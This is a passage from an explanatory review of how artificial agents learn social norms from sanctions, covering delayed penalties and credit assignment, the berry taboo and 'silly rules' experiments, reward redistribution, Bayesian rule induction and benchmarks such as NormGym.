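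Agents treated a tell or a hint as a possible future sanction, giving a tell 50% of the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30%. Tzeng and colleagues adapt the potential-based formula by multiplying the new state's potential by this weight, so the terms no longer cancel. With a potential of 5 on the queue and a weight of 0.3, joining would add only 1.35 points, while leaving would still subtract 5. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same therefore doesn't apply to Nest, which is appropriate if a hint is meant to change what an agent does.

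The researchers compared five societies. In four of them, agents reacted with the same overall probability of 38%, so Nest's better results weren't just due to its agents getting more information. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Society | Reactions to violations | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | None | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
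| Penalty | Sanctions | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Tell | Sanctions and messages | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Emote | Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Nest | Sanctions and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

Sanctions alone were nearly enough to establish the norm of staying at home, and hints raised compliance only from 96% to 99%. The large difference in deaths is probably due more to vaccination, which no norm required. Vaccination rates in the other societies with sanctions were less than half the rate in the society with no reactions. A likely reason is that the clinic counted as a public place and agents sometimes mistook healthy visitors for sick ones, so a trip to get vaccinated could end in quarantine. Pac-Man agents that avoided the ghosts they were allowed to eat had a similar problem.

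The evidence that hints work better than plain messages is weaker. Nest agents also experienced guilt or pleasure when they broke or kept the norm, while the agents that received messages did not. Emotions without predicted sanctions did worse than sanctions alone, so the combination seems to matter, but the experiment didn't test messages combined with guilt. The simulation also assumed that agents always understood one another and never lied, whereas a real customer could scowl at the person next in line to get ahead of them.

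Language-model agents can use words without converting them into rewards. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) had four of them play a Stag Hunt, in which hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but a player who tries it without enough help does badly. Letting each agent send a single word beforehand raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Training through a series of increasingly complex games was less reliable, and in one game with punishment it lowered the agents' payoffs by 27.4%. Short messages suit the Stag Hunt because a player who expects the others to cooperate already does best by joining them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could promise to cooperate and still get a higher payoff by defecting.

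## What happens when the penalty comes long after the act?

Penalties often arrive late. A shop might check its camera footage once a week and only then ban the customers who jumped the queue. Delay weakens a penalty because agents discount future losses. It also makes the penalty harder to learn from, because an agent does many other things between the violation and the loss. A designer can make up for discounting with a larger penalty, but that doesn't help the agent work out which of its actions caused it.

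### How much larger must a late penalty be?

At the counter, with a discount factor of 0.9, jumping the queue is worth 2.8 points more than waiting. A penalty P that arrives k steps after the jump is worth only 0.9ᵏ × P at the time of the jump, so the agent waits only if

P > 2.8 / 0.9ᵏ

An immediate penalty has to exceed 2.8 points to deter jumping. The threshold rises to about 8.0 points if the penalty arrives ten steps late, about 23 after twenty steps, and over 100,000 after 100 steps. If the shop catches only half of the jumpers, all of these thresholds double.

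The thresholds rise much more slowly for a patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, jumping is worth only 2.08 points more than waiting, and a penalty of 5.7 points outweighs that gain even if it arrives 100 steps late.

Even a large penalty won't deter an agent if it arrives after the agent's rewards have stopped counting. For example, if training treats each eight-step visit to the shop as a separate episode, the agent never receives a penalty due at step ten. The designer has to apply the penalty before the agent leaves or treat several visits as one episode.

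### Which action was to blame?

Suppose an agent jumps the queue, takes a napkin, pays, chooses a table, eats, and then loses 12 points. The loss could be due to the jump, the napkin or the table. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss.

One common approach, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimate for each step towards the reward at that step plus the estimate for the next one. A penalty therefore affects estimates only one step further back with each visit. Suppose the penalty comes ten steps after the jump, the agent repeats exactly the same lunch, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. After 50 visits, the estimate for jumping reflects less than 1% of the penalty, and after 100 visits about 42%.

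A delayed penalty can cause a worse problem if customers who waited sit at the same tables as those who jumped the queue. If the state doesn't record who jumped, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the value of sitting at a table for everyone, so jumping looks no worse than waiting. Adding an automaton's record of the violation to the state solves this.

Monte Carlo methods instead wait until the end of the visit and credit each action with the total reward that followed it. This links the jump to the penalty after a single visit, but it also links the jump to every other later reward. If ten other rewards each vary independently by about 5 points, their sum varies by about 16, so the agent may need hundreds of visits to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points.

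*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, as the delay grows, temporal-difference learning can need exponentially more updates and a late reward can add noise to Monte Carlo estimates for exponentially more states.

### The poisonous berry

Köster and colleagues built a game to study this problem. They described it in a 2020 preprint and extended it in their 2022 paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Each population has 12 learners with separate neural networks, and eight of them, chosen at random, play in each 1,000-step episode. They walk around a small world, see only their surroundings, and eat berries of 24 colours. A berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone.

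One colour of berry is poisonous. Eating it brings the usual 4 points, but 100 steps later the poison takes effect, and from then on every berry the agent eats brings only 1 point. Nothing in the game shows that an agent has been poisoned.

Avoiding this berry is clearly worthwhile. Suppose an agent eats one berry every five steps. The poison then costs it 3 points every five steps, starting 100 steps after the poisonous berry. With the game's discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth

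3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 22 points

at the time of eating, compared with a gain of 4. Eating the berry pays only in about the last 120 steps of an episode, when too little time is left for the poison to do much harm. Discounting therefore can't explain a failure to avoid it.

Yet agents that had to find this out for themselves never did, and the time they spent poisoned didn't fall during training. At the rate assumed above, an agent eats about 20 other berries before the poison takes effect. If all colours were equally common, an agent that ate at random would also eat about eight poisonous berries in an episode, and only the first would do any harm. The training method made the link even harder to learn, because the networks were trained on snippets of 100 steps, and a snippet that contains the first poisonous berry ends before the harm shows, or just as it starts.

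In another version of the game, the poisonous berry is taboo. When an agent eats one, the others immediately see it change colour, though it can't see this mark itself. Any agent can fire a "punishing beam" at another, in which case the target loses 35 points and the shooter loses 20. The shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, but only if the target is marked. The mark then disappears.

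With the taboo, agents quickly learned to avoid the poisonous berry. A loss of 35 points soon after eating is much easier to connect to the berry than a slow loss that starts 100 steps later. Each punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points, but an agent that eats one berry every five steps loses 540 points by the end of an episode if it is poisoned at the start. Once the agents had learned the basics, groups with the taboo earned more in total than groups without it, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

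### Punishing comes before complying

The agents in the taboo groups learned in a consistent order. Punishing unmarked agents hurts both sides, and they stopped doing this first. Then they became better at catching marked agents, so justified punishments rose. They started eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments fell again because there were fewer violations to punish.

This order makes sense because a mark lasts until somebody punishes the marked agent. When the others aim badly or are slow to give chase, the sanction comes late or not at all, and the offender again has to guess which berry caused it. An agent can learn to comply only once the others punish quickly and reliably. Similarly, a queue-jumper may not know what they did wrong if the clerk takes ten minutes to confront them.

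Agents can also use the same punishing skills for every taboo, since they have to find, chase and hit a marked player whatever that player ate, but to comply they must recognise each taboo's forbidden berry before eating it. Köster and colleagues therefore suspected that even a pointless second taboo would help, because it would give agents more practice at punishing.

They tested this by adding a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same mark and punishment as the taboo on the poisonous one. Such a "silly rule" wastes effort, because agents give up good food and punish others for eating it. Early in training, groups with the silly rule ate more taboo berries and punished more often than groups with only one taboo. But they learned faster to avoid the poisonous berry, and later they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though their world contained twice as many of them.

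The researchers divided training into ten stages and compared 15 populations that had only the useful taboo with 15 that also had a silly rule. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages, though the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The silly rule made learning faster, but groups with only the useful taboo later caught up.

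The 2022 version adds tests of single agents in an empty room with one object. In these tests, agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry, so the difference doesn't depend on which other agents are present. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on also spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and could be due to chance. It may be weaker because nearly all of these populations punished a lot. Comparing populations with and without the silly rule gives stronger evidence than these correlations, because the researchers decided which populations got the rule.

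The researchers note that 12 learners are too few to represent a human society, and they leave tests of larger populations to later work. The experiments are good evidence that a pointless rule can help, but a designer can't use them to predict when it will.

A larger limitation is that the game supplied most of the norm. It contained the list of taboo berries, marked every offender without error, and gave agents what the researchers acknowledge was an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing offenders. The agents had to learn to enforce and comply with a rule, but they didn't have to discover that the berry was poisonous. They would have enforced a taboo on the healthiest berry just as readily, as the silly rule shows. An immediate punishment can substitute for a delayed harm only if somebody already knows which act is harmful.

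### Pointless rules as a source of information

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, which introduced the term "silly rules", gives a different reason why they might be useful. Its human example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who use only dark feathers on their arrows. Bright feathers would work too, but the others mock the one man who uses them. Someone who sees this learns that the group still punishes rule-breakers, without waiting for a serious offence.

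*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* tests this idea with simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can leave the group at any time, so they need to know whether most members are punishers.

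In one simulation, 60% of the members were punishers, but everyone had become unsure of this. They were so unsure that meeting a single non-punisher lowered a member's estimate from 60% to 40%, which was too low for staying to seem worthwhile. In groups with nine silly interactions for every important one, members gathered evidence quickly and with little loss. About 75% of these groups survived the test period, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising.

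When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. The earlier collapse is also an advantage, because members of a group with so few punishers do better by leaving.

The benefit disappears if punishers lose too many points to silly rules. Punishers give up a fraction of a point in every interaction to signal that they will punish. At 0.02 points per interaction, a punisher loses 0.2 points over nine silly interactions and one important one. With 60% punishers, a member gains only 0.1 points on average from the important interaction, because the member is the victim half the time. Groups with many silly rules therefore collapsed at this rate, even though their members had been right to trust one another.

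Silly rules help for different reasons in this model and in the berry game. Group members in this model already know how to punish but need to find out whether others will, whereas the berry-eaters need practice at punishing. Wynn and colleagues use silly rules to test language models on 48 norms that are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

### When the enforcers react to old information

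Enforcers can also be slow to learn how agents are behaving. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models an institution that punishes more often when more agents break the rules, but relies on out-of-date figures. While those figures show few violations, the institution rarely punishes and violations spread. When the figures later show the increase, it punishes more often and continues to do so after most agents have gone back to complying, and the cycle then repeats.

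Let a be the gain from breaking the rule and C the cost of being punished. Agents are indifferent when the chance of punishment is a/C. At the counter, with a gain of 2.8 points and a sanction of 5.6, this happens when the shop punishes half of the jumpers. Itkin proves that the group settles down at this balance if the institution's figures are current, but that it swings back and forth once the delay exceeds

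Δ = π / (2ka × x(1 − x) × (1 − a/C))

Here x is the share of violators at the balance point, and k measures how sharply the institution steps up punishment as violations increase. An institution that tolerates violations up to some level and then suddenly cracks down has a high k, so even a short delay can destabilise it.

Itkin also simulated 240 learning agents. A run counted as a "runaway" if the most serious violators made up more than 40% of the group at any time in the second half of the run. Runaways occurred in 10% of runs without delay, 44% with a delay of ten steps and 72% with a delay of thirty. In another test, with the delay fixed at 15 steps, a sharper institutional response raised the runaway rate from 16% to 64%.

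Learning partly protected the agents from these swings. Agents without memory, which reacted only to the current level of enforcement, were perfectly stable without delay but ran away in 96% of runs once the delay reached eight steps. Learners ran away in only 66% of runs even at a delay of 20 steps, because their estimates still reflected earlier punishments. However, fewer than half of the learners' runs were stable even without delay, so delay was not the only cause of their instability.

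The cycle arises because each agent's risk of punishment depends on how many others were breaking the rule. If a shop bans every queue-jumper it finds on last week's footage, however many there are, the punishment comes late but doesn't create this cycle.

### Moving a late loss back to its cause

A group can't make a harmful act taboo if nobody knows which act it is, but an agent may be able to find it in its own records. *RUDDER* does this by training a neural network with a memory to predict an episode's total reward from what has happened so far. Each action is then rewarded by the change it causes in the prediction, which replaces the original late reward in a process called reward redistribution.

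Suppose jumping the queue brings 10 points and a 12-point penalty ten steps later, for a total of −2 without discounting, while waiting brings 8. If the agent has jumped half the time, the network predicts a total of 3 points when the agent enters the shop. If the agent jumps, the prediction falls to −2, so the jump receives −5. If it waits, the prediction rises to 8, so waiting receives +5. Taking a napkin doesn't change the prediction and receives nothing. The agent can now compare jumping and waiting without looking ten steps ahead.

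Reward redistribution keeps each episode's total reward the same, so the best policy doesn't change. Like potential-based shaping, it therefore can't get an agent to follow a norm that lowers the agent's total reward. The penalty must already exist and be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the norm. But potential-based shaping leaves the late penalty where it was, so learning can still be very slow. In one test by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right ones lost the agent 50 points immediately and brought 150 at the end, while any others brought 50 immediately. As the delay grew, *RUDDER*'s advantage over potential-based methods increased exponentially.

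The guarantee about the best policy assumes that the agent doesn't discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 3-point penalty that arrives ten steps after the jump counts for only about 1 point when the agent decides whether to jump. If the penalty is moved back to the jump, it counts for the full 3 points, which is enough to make the agent wait. A designer who wants the agent to follow the norm may welcome this change.

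Results on more complex tasks were modest. Across 52 Atari video games, adding *RUDDER* to a standard algorithm raised the final score on 29 and lowered it on 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays. The network has trouble with very long sequences, and its prediction errors can reward or penalise actions that didn't affect the outcome.

Some later methods don't use such a network. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the total equally among all steps. After a bad visit, taking a napkin gets as much blame as the jump. Over many visits, the jump ends up with more blame, because the agent also takes napkins on good visits.

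### Late feedback in language-model agents

Developers who train language-model agents by reinforcement learning face the same problem on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on it. An agent may take from ten to more than a hundred turns before it receives a single reward for success or failure. Common methods give every piece of text in the episode the same credit, so a mistake at turn 3 lowers the credit for dozens of good actions that followed.

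*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that this reinforces useless actions in successful episodes and suppresses useful ones in failed episodes. For example, an agent learns to jump the queue if it then serves its user well, and learns not to wait its turn if it then drops the tray.

One remedy is to have a language model review the episode afterwards. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how likely the model is to choose each action before and after it receives feedback on what happened. For example, if the feedback makes the model much less likely to jump, the method attributes the penalty to the jump. This is quick, but it depends on the model's estimate of the cause.

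A more reliable test is to return to the moment before the action, try something else and compare the results. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if the software restores the situation exactly and everything afterwards follows the same rules. It can be impossible to tell from a log alone even whether an action helped or hurt, because the log may omit something that influenced both the action and the result. A real shop can't be restarted from a saved state as a simulated one can. Only four of the 56 main methods in the review deal with several agents, whose reactions make causes even harder to isolate.

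After training, a language-model agent can still learn from late feedback by reasoning about it, if it remembers what it did. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year. About a third of the clients offered attractive contracts but secretly increased the work after the agent accepted, which made the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agents could identify these clients only from a pattern of failed contracts, and they saw only their last 20 turns and any notes they had written for themselves.

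Half of the models accepted contracts from the bad clients more often than if they had chosen at random. Failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and use of the notes was the best predictor of success. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better, but the memory problem doesn't depend on the model's intelligence. If a sanction arrives 30 turns after a violation and the agent sees only the last 20, it can't see the violation unless it wrote it down. In two-thirds of the runs, the notes never mentioned a list of clients to avoid.

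## Can agents learn a norm from seeing who is punished?

In the berry game, agents learned to punish and to comply, but the designer wrote the list of taboos and rewarded agents for punishing the right targets. A robot that starts work in an unfamiliar shop has no such list and can only work out the rules by watching what people do and whom they object to.

### Learning to predict a sanction

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that need no list of rules. In their games, an agent can fire a beam at any other agent within range. Each time an agent has the chance to fire, all agents receive a record of what that agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. The researchers compare the record to a shared database of which drivers honked at which others, and when.

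Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that estimates from a scene the probability that an agent in that position would fire. Suppose a shop's records contain 50 scenes in which somebody walked past a line, and other customers objected in 40 of them. A classifier trained well on these records would give a similar scene a probability of about 0.8.

The classifier also affects the agent's rewards. An agent that fires gains a small bonus if its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and otherwise loses twice as much. This gives it a reason to punish whatever the group punishes. It gets no bonus for complying, but it learns to comply because the others fire at it when it doesn't.

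In the first of two games, 16 agents share a field with 384 berry patches, each red, green or blue. Half of the agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. Agents can replant a patch in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. The group gains from agreeing on a colour, but its two halves want different ones, and every agent would rather eat berries than replant patches.

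The second game is a version of Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans up pollution. This version has two kinds of pollution, and cleaning helps only if the group concentrates on one of them. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and agents that eat without working turn grey.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learners that had no classifier, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game. Groups with classifiers were better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment. The difference was in whom they hit rather than a drop in fighting, as the number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game.

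The norm starts almost by accident. Early in training, agents fire at random or to drive a rival away from a berry. If there is any pattern in whom they hit, the classifiers learn it and the bonus leads every agent to fire in line with it, which strengthens the pattern.

In further tests in the pollution game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but worse than agents with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose early on and then fell. The researchers aren't sure why. One plausible reason is that once nobody plants the wrong colour, nobody is punished for it, and the classifiers may lose what they learned about the group's disapproval. The researchers therefore stop training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, which also prevents them from learning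 a new norm if the group's norm changes.

The classifier judges a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible trace, and queue-jumping usually leaves none.

### Putting probabilities on rules

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, agents instead start with a list of possible rules and work out which of them the group follows. They assume that the others share some set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests, so if somebody passes up an obvious gain, a norm is a likely explanation.

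The agent updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose a newcomer at the counter gives the rule "don't jump the queue" a probability of 5% and then sees a customer wait. It needs to know how likely that was with the rule and without it. The paper's agents assume that others choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. Without the rule, jumping is worth 10 points and waiting 7.2, so the customer would wait with a probability of

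e^7.2 / (e^7.2 + e^10) ≈ 0.057

Suppose that with the rule, a jump brings a loss of 5 points. Jumping is then worth only 5, and the same formula gives a probability of about 0.90 for waiting. The new probability of the rule is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.057) ≈ 0.45

A second customer who waits raises it to 93%, and a third to 99.5%. If a fourth customer then jumps, it falls only to about 96%, because people sometimes break rules. A customer who waits because the clerk has left the counter provides no evidence, since he would wait with or without the rule.

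The paper's experiments don't include punishment, but the same calculation can account for it. Suppose others object to half of all jumps if the rule exists and to 1% if it doesn't. If a newcomer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the rule exists, seeing a jump that draws an objection raises that to 22%, and seeing one that draws none lowers it to 0.3%. The objection is strong evidence for the rule, but the jump is evidence against it, so in this example a punished jump is weaker evidence for the rule than one customer who waits.

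The researchers tested their method in a world with apple trees, a river that gets dirty, and agents with different jobs. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, they didn't pick apples where few were left, and cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible rules.

After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, or about four of the five, whereas reinforcement learners in comparable games need millions of steps. However, it had also accepted roughly nine rules that weren't real norms, so only 32% of the rules it accepted were real.

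Some of these false rules arose by accident. The cleaners never let the river become very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The agent judges each rule separately, so evidence for a rule to clean the river at 30% dirt also supports a rule to clean it at 40%.

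The newcomer also missed a real norm, the duty of farmers to pay the cleaners. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase a moving cleaner to hand over the apples. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 40%, because it couldn't distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfil from one that doesn't exist.

In another experiment, old agents "died" and were replaced by newcomers who knew no norms. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each duty applied to a single job, so a newcomer had at most one experienced colleague to learn it from. A group that started without any norms also converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose, because each agent tried out possible rules and took the others' behaviour as evidence.

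This method is fast because of what the designer supplies, including the list of possible rules and a model of how the world works. If a shop's queue follows a rule that isn't on the list, the agent can't learn it. A language model could help, since it can write its own hypotheses in ordinary words.

### Working out whom the group obeys

Many groups have an authority that announces the rules, such as a chief or a court. A newcomer who knows which authority the group follows doesn't have to infer every rule separately. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 agents an extra component for identifying that authority.

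The agents live in a farming village with five crops. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which crop everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong crop. The newcomer's only instruction is to be a good citizen.

Before the newcomer acts, its normative module uses the language model to predict whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It then compares these predictions with what happens. Each chieftain has a weight, which falls when the chieftain's view doesn't match the villagers' reactions. If the weight halves after each mismatch, a chieftain who is wrong four times has a sixteenth of the weight of one who is always right.

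In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers ignored him and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five other villagers, the newcomer with the module almost stopped picking apples, while one without the module kept picking many. With only one other villager, even the newcomer with the module often followed the chieftain. In the second experiment, the village had several chieftains, and the villagers obeyed the one who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the one without it often failed to settle on apples.

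This is an easy version of the problem because some villagers' complaints named the chieftain whom the newcomer had disobeyed. Most real sanctions carry much less information. There were also only three runs per setting.

### When the only sanction is silence

Wynn and colleagues made the sanction as uninformative as possible. In their experiment, a newcomer agent discusses difficult exam questions with two others, who can help it find the right answer. The two follow an arbitrary norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer's message doesn't follow the norm, they reply only "No response."

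A newcomer that remembered the last ten discussions but had no special component for norms almost never learned to comply, even when it ran on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. The researchers then added several kinds of normative module, which rewrite the newcomer's message before it goes out. One imitates the style of the other agents, another first tries to state their rule, and a third compares messages that got a reply with messages that didn't. These modules helped considerably, but how much depended on the norm and the language model.

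They also copied habits that weren't part of the norm. In one test, the norm required a certain symbol, and the other agents also had three harmless habits that nobody enforced, including using the made-up word "velmish". One module treated all four as required in every message. Newcomers that followed the norm better generally also copied the irrelevant habits more, even when the researchers penalised them for it. Modules that took sanctions into account copied these habits less, but still copied them.

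An agent at the counter that made this mistake would wait its turn but also put on a hat because the other customers were wearing them. The hat is harmless, but a newcomer who can't tell rules from habits will also be slow to notice when a habit changes but the rule stays the same.

### Fifty hidden norms

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test so far with NormGym. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simulated café and has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community follows one hidden norm. When an agent breaks it, a red cross appears on that agent for one step, visible to everyone.

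There are 50 norms in four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when they may move. For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue. In one, the line goes one step to the right of the counter and then straight back.
- Allocation norms divide up space. For example, at most two agents may be in a marked area at once.

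The norms are arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training data. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and at each step it chooses a move and writes down its best guess about the norm. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. Its final guess then stays fixed during six tests, three in the same café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues set up every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm and an agent can't pass by luck.

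The table shows how often agents finished the errand without a violation in the café. The last column shows the share of goals they reached, with or without violations.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 86.3% |
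| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 100% |

Four small open models passed between 0% and 3.3% of the tests. The better models did only slightly worse in new places, where Claude Opus 5 passed 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 40.7%, so they had mostly learned a rule and not just a route through the café.

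The main difficulty was inferring the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56% of the tests when it had to infer the norm and 9.3% when the prompt stated it. Queues were especially hard for it. It passed 20.8% of the queueing tests without help and 91.7% when told the shape of the line.

The human figure of 88% counts only the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

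### Evidence the models didn't use

The stronger models improved their guesses during the first 50 steps but made little progress afterwards, although they kept breaking the norm and getting red crosses for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. By contrast, most human participants said they relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

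In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of somebody from another social group. It kept this hypothesis from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red cross. In NormGym every violation gets a cross, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the hypothesis. Even if the community had punished only a tenth of violations, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would have been about one in 80 million. The model revised its hypothesis only when it got a cross itself.

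The set-up may have contributed to this. The prompt contained the last ten steps and a list of earlier steps at which the newcomer itself had been penalised, so its own mistakes stayed in the prompt longer than others' did. But ten steps would still have included around 30 of those 173 moves, so the short history can't be the whole explanation.

Like the Bayesian newcomer, the models inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final guess, and 43% of its rules had nothing to do with the norm. For one queueing norm, it described the line correctly but added areas to avoid and a route to the exit. Extra rules like these lower a model's score only if they keep it from finishing its errand.

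NormGym's results on imitation are more encouraging than those of Wynn and colleagues. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm, though in one case it misread the pauses as part of a queueing rule. The red crosses probably help because they show exactly which move was wrong, whereas "No response." could refer to any word in a message.

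In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) also found signs that strong models learn from others. They put models into simulated group chats with a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with dark humour instead of sympathy. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour 84.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the weakest of the six models. Models responded to direct criticism more often than to mocking imitation (80.4% against 61.4%).

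Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a norm less often after their first violation if they had seen more examples of it beforehand (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). Four open models showed no such pattern. This is weaker evidence than NormGym's, because a model that finds a norm easy will tend to break it rarely and to first break it late, after many examples. Models could also guess the norms from experience, since real groups might have them. Even so, existing habits made some norms harder to follow. All six models complied almost perfectly when a group used informal address, but only 64.3% of the time on average when it used formal address.

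### Can training fix this?

Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. The best training combined two exercises, choosing a permitted move and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised the share of tests passed from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 tests (three per norm).

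The model learned the exercises, judging other agents' moves with 83.6% accuracy on norms it hadn't seen in training. The untrained model's accuracy was 53.4%, little better than guessing. But in the full task the trained model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. There it had to gather evidence about the norm itself while running an errand in the café, whereas the exercise prompts already contained a history with enough evidence to work out the norm. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

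Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly in a different way. The researchers trained DQN, one of the algorithms from the Pac-Man experiments, separately for each norm over a million steps. The agent gained 10 points for reaching a goal, and lost 20 for a violation and 5 for a collision. The researchers tried two kinds of neural network and, in a further test, removed both penalties.

| Network | Penalties | Goals reached | Errand finished without violations |
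|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | 100% | 6.7% |
| Simple | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Image-processing | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Image-processing | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Without penalties, the agents ran their errands almost perfectly but ignored the norm. With penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of the tests they only waited. They had learned that moving could be penalised, but not which moves to avoid. The researchers removed the norm and collision penalties together, so the collision penalty may explain part of the difference.

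Rewarding every step towards the goal got the agents moving again. The simple network then reached 39.0% of its goals and the other network 54.7%, but they finished without violations in only 8.7% and 7.3% of tests. The Pac-Man agents, which complied far better, had trained for 20 times as long, with penalties that the researchers had found by search. More training might help here too, but an agent that needs a million steps to learn each norm isn't much use to a shop that needs it to start work within days.

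### When the norm itself is bad

Even an agent that learned perfectly from punishment would copy whatever norms its group enforces, because the sanctions for a harmful norm look the same as those for a useful one. Anagnou and Salge cite a 1992 finding by the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that a group can keep up nearly any behaviour by punishing those who deviate, whatever else that behaviour leads to.

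Some of NormGym's norms are rules of segregation. Each agent belongs to a group with orange, green or blue shirts, and several norms assign each group its own door or seating area. One lets agents share an area only if they all belong to the same group. A model gets the same score for learning these norms as for learning the shape of a queue. That is reasonable in a test of learning ability, but a high score doesn't show that an agent would behave well in a group with bad norms.

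Some of the berry-growing groups in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments settled on a poor norm that no designer had imposed. They planted blue, which no agent preferred, because a few agents had happened to plant blue early on and the classifiers learned to label it as approved. In a field of one colour, a blue berry is worth 1 point to every agent, while a red one is worth an average of 1.5. The blue norm therefore earns a group about a third less than a red norm would, but it is still much better than an even mix of colours, which grows only a third as many berries. The researchers warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

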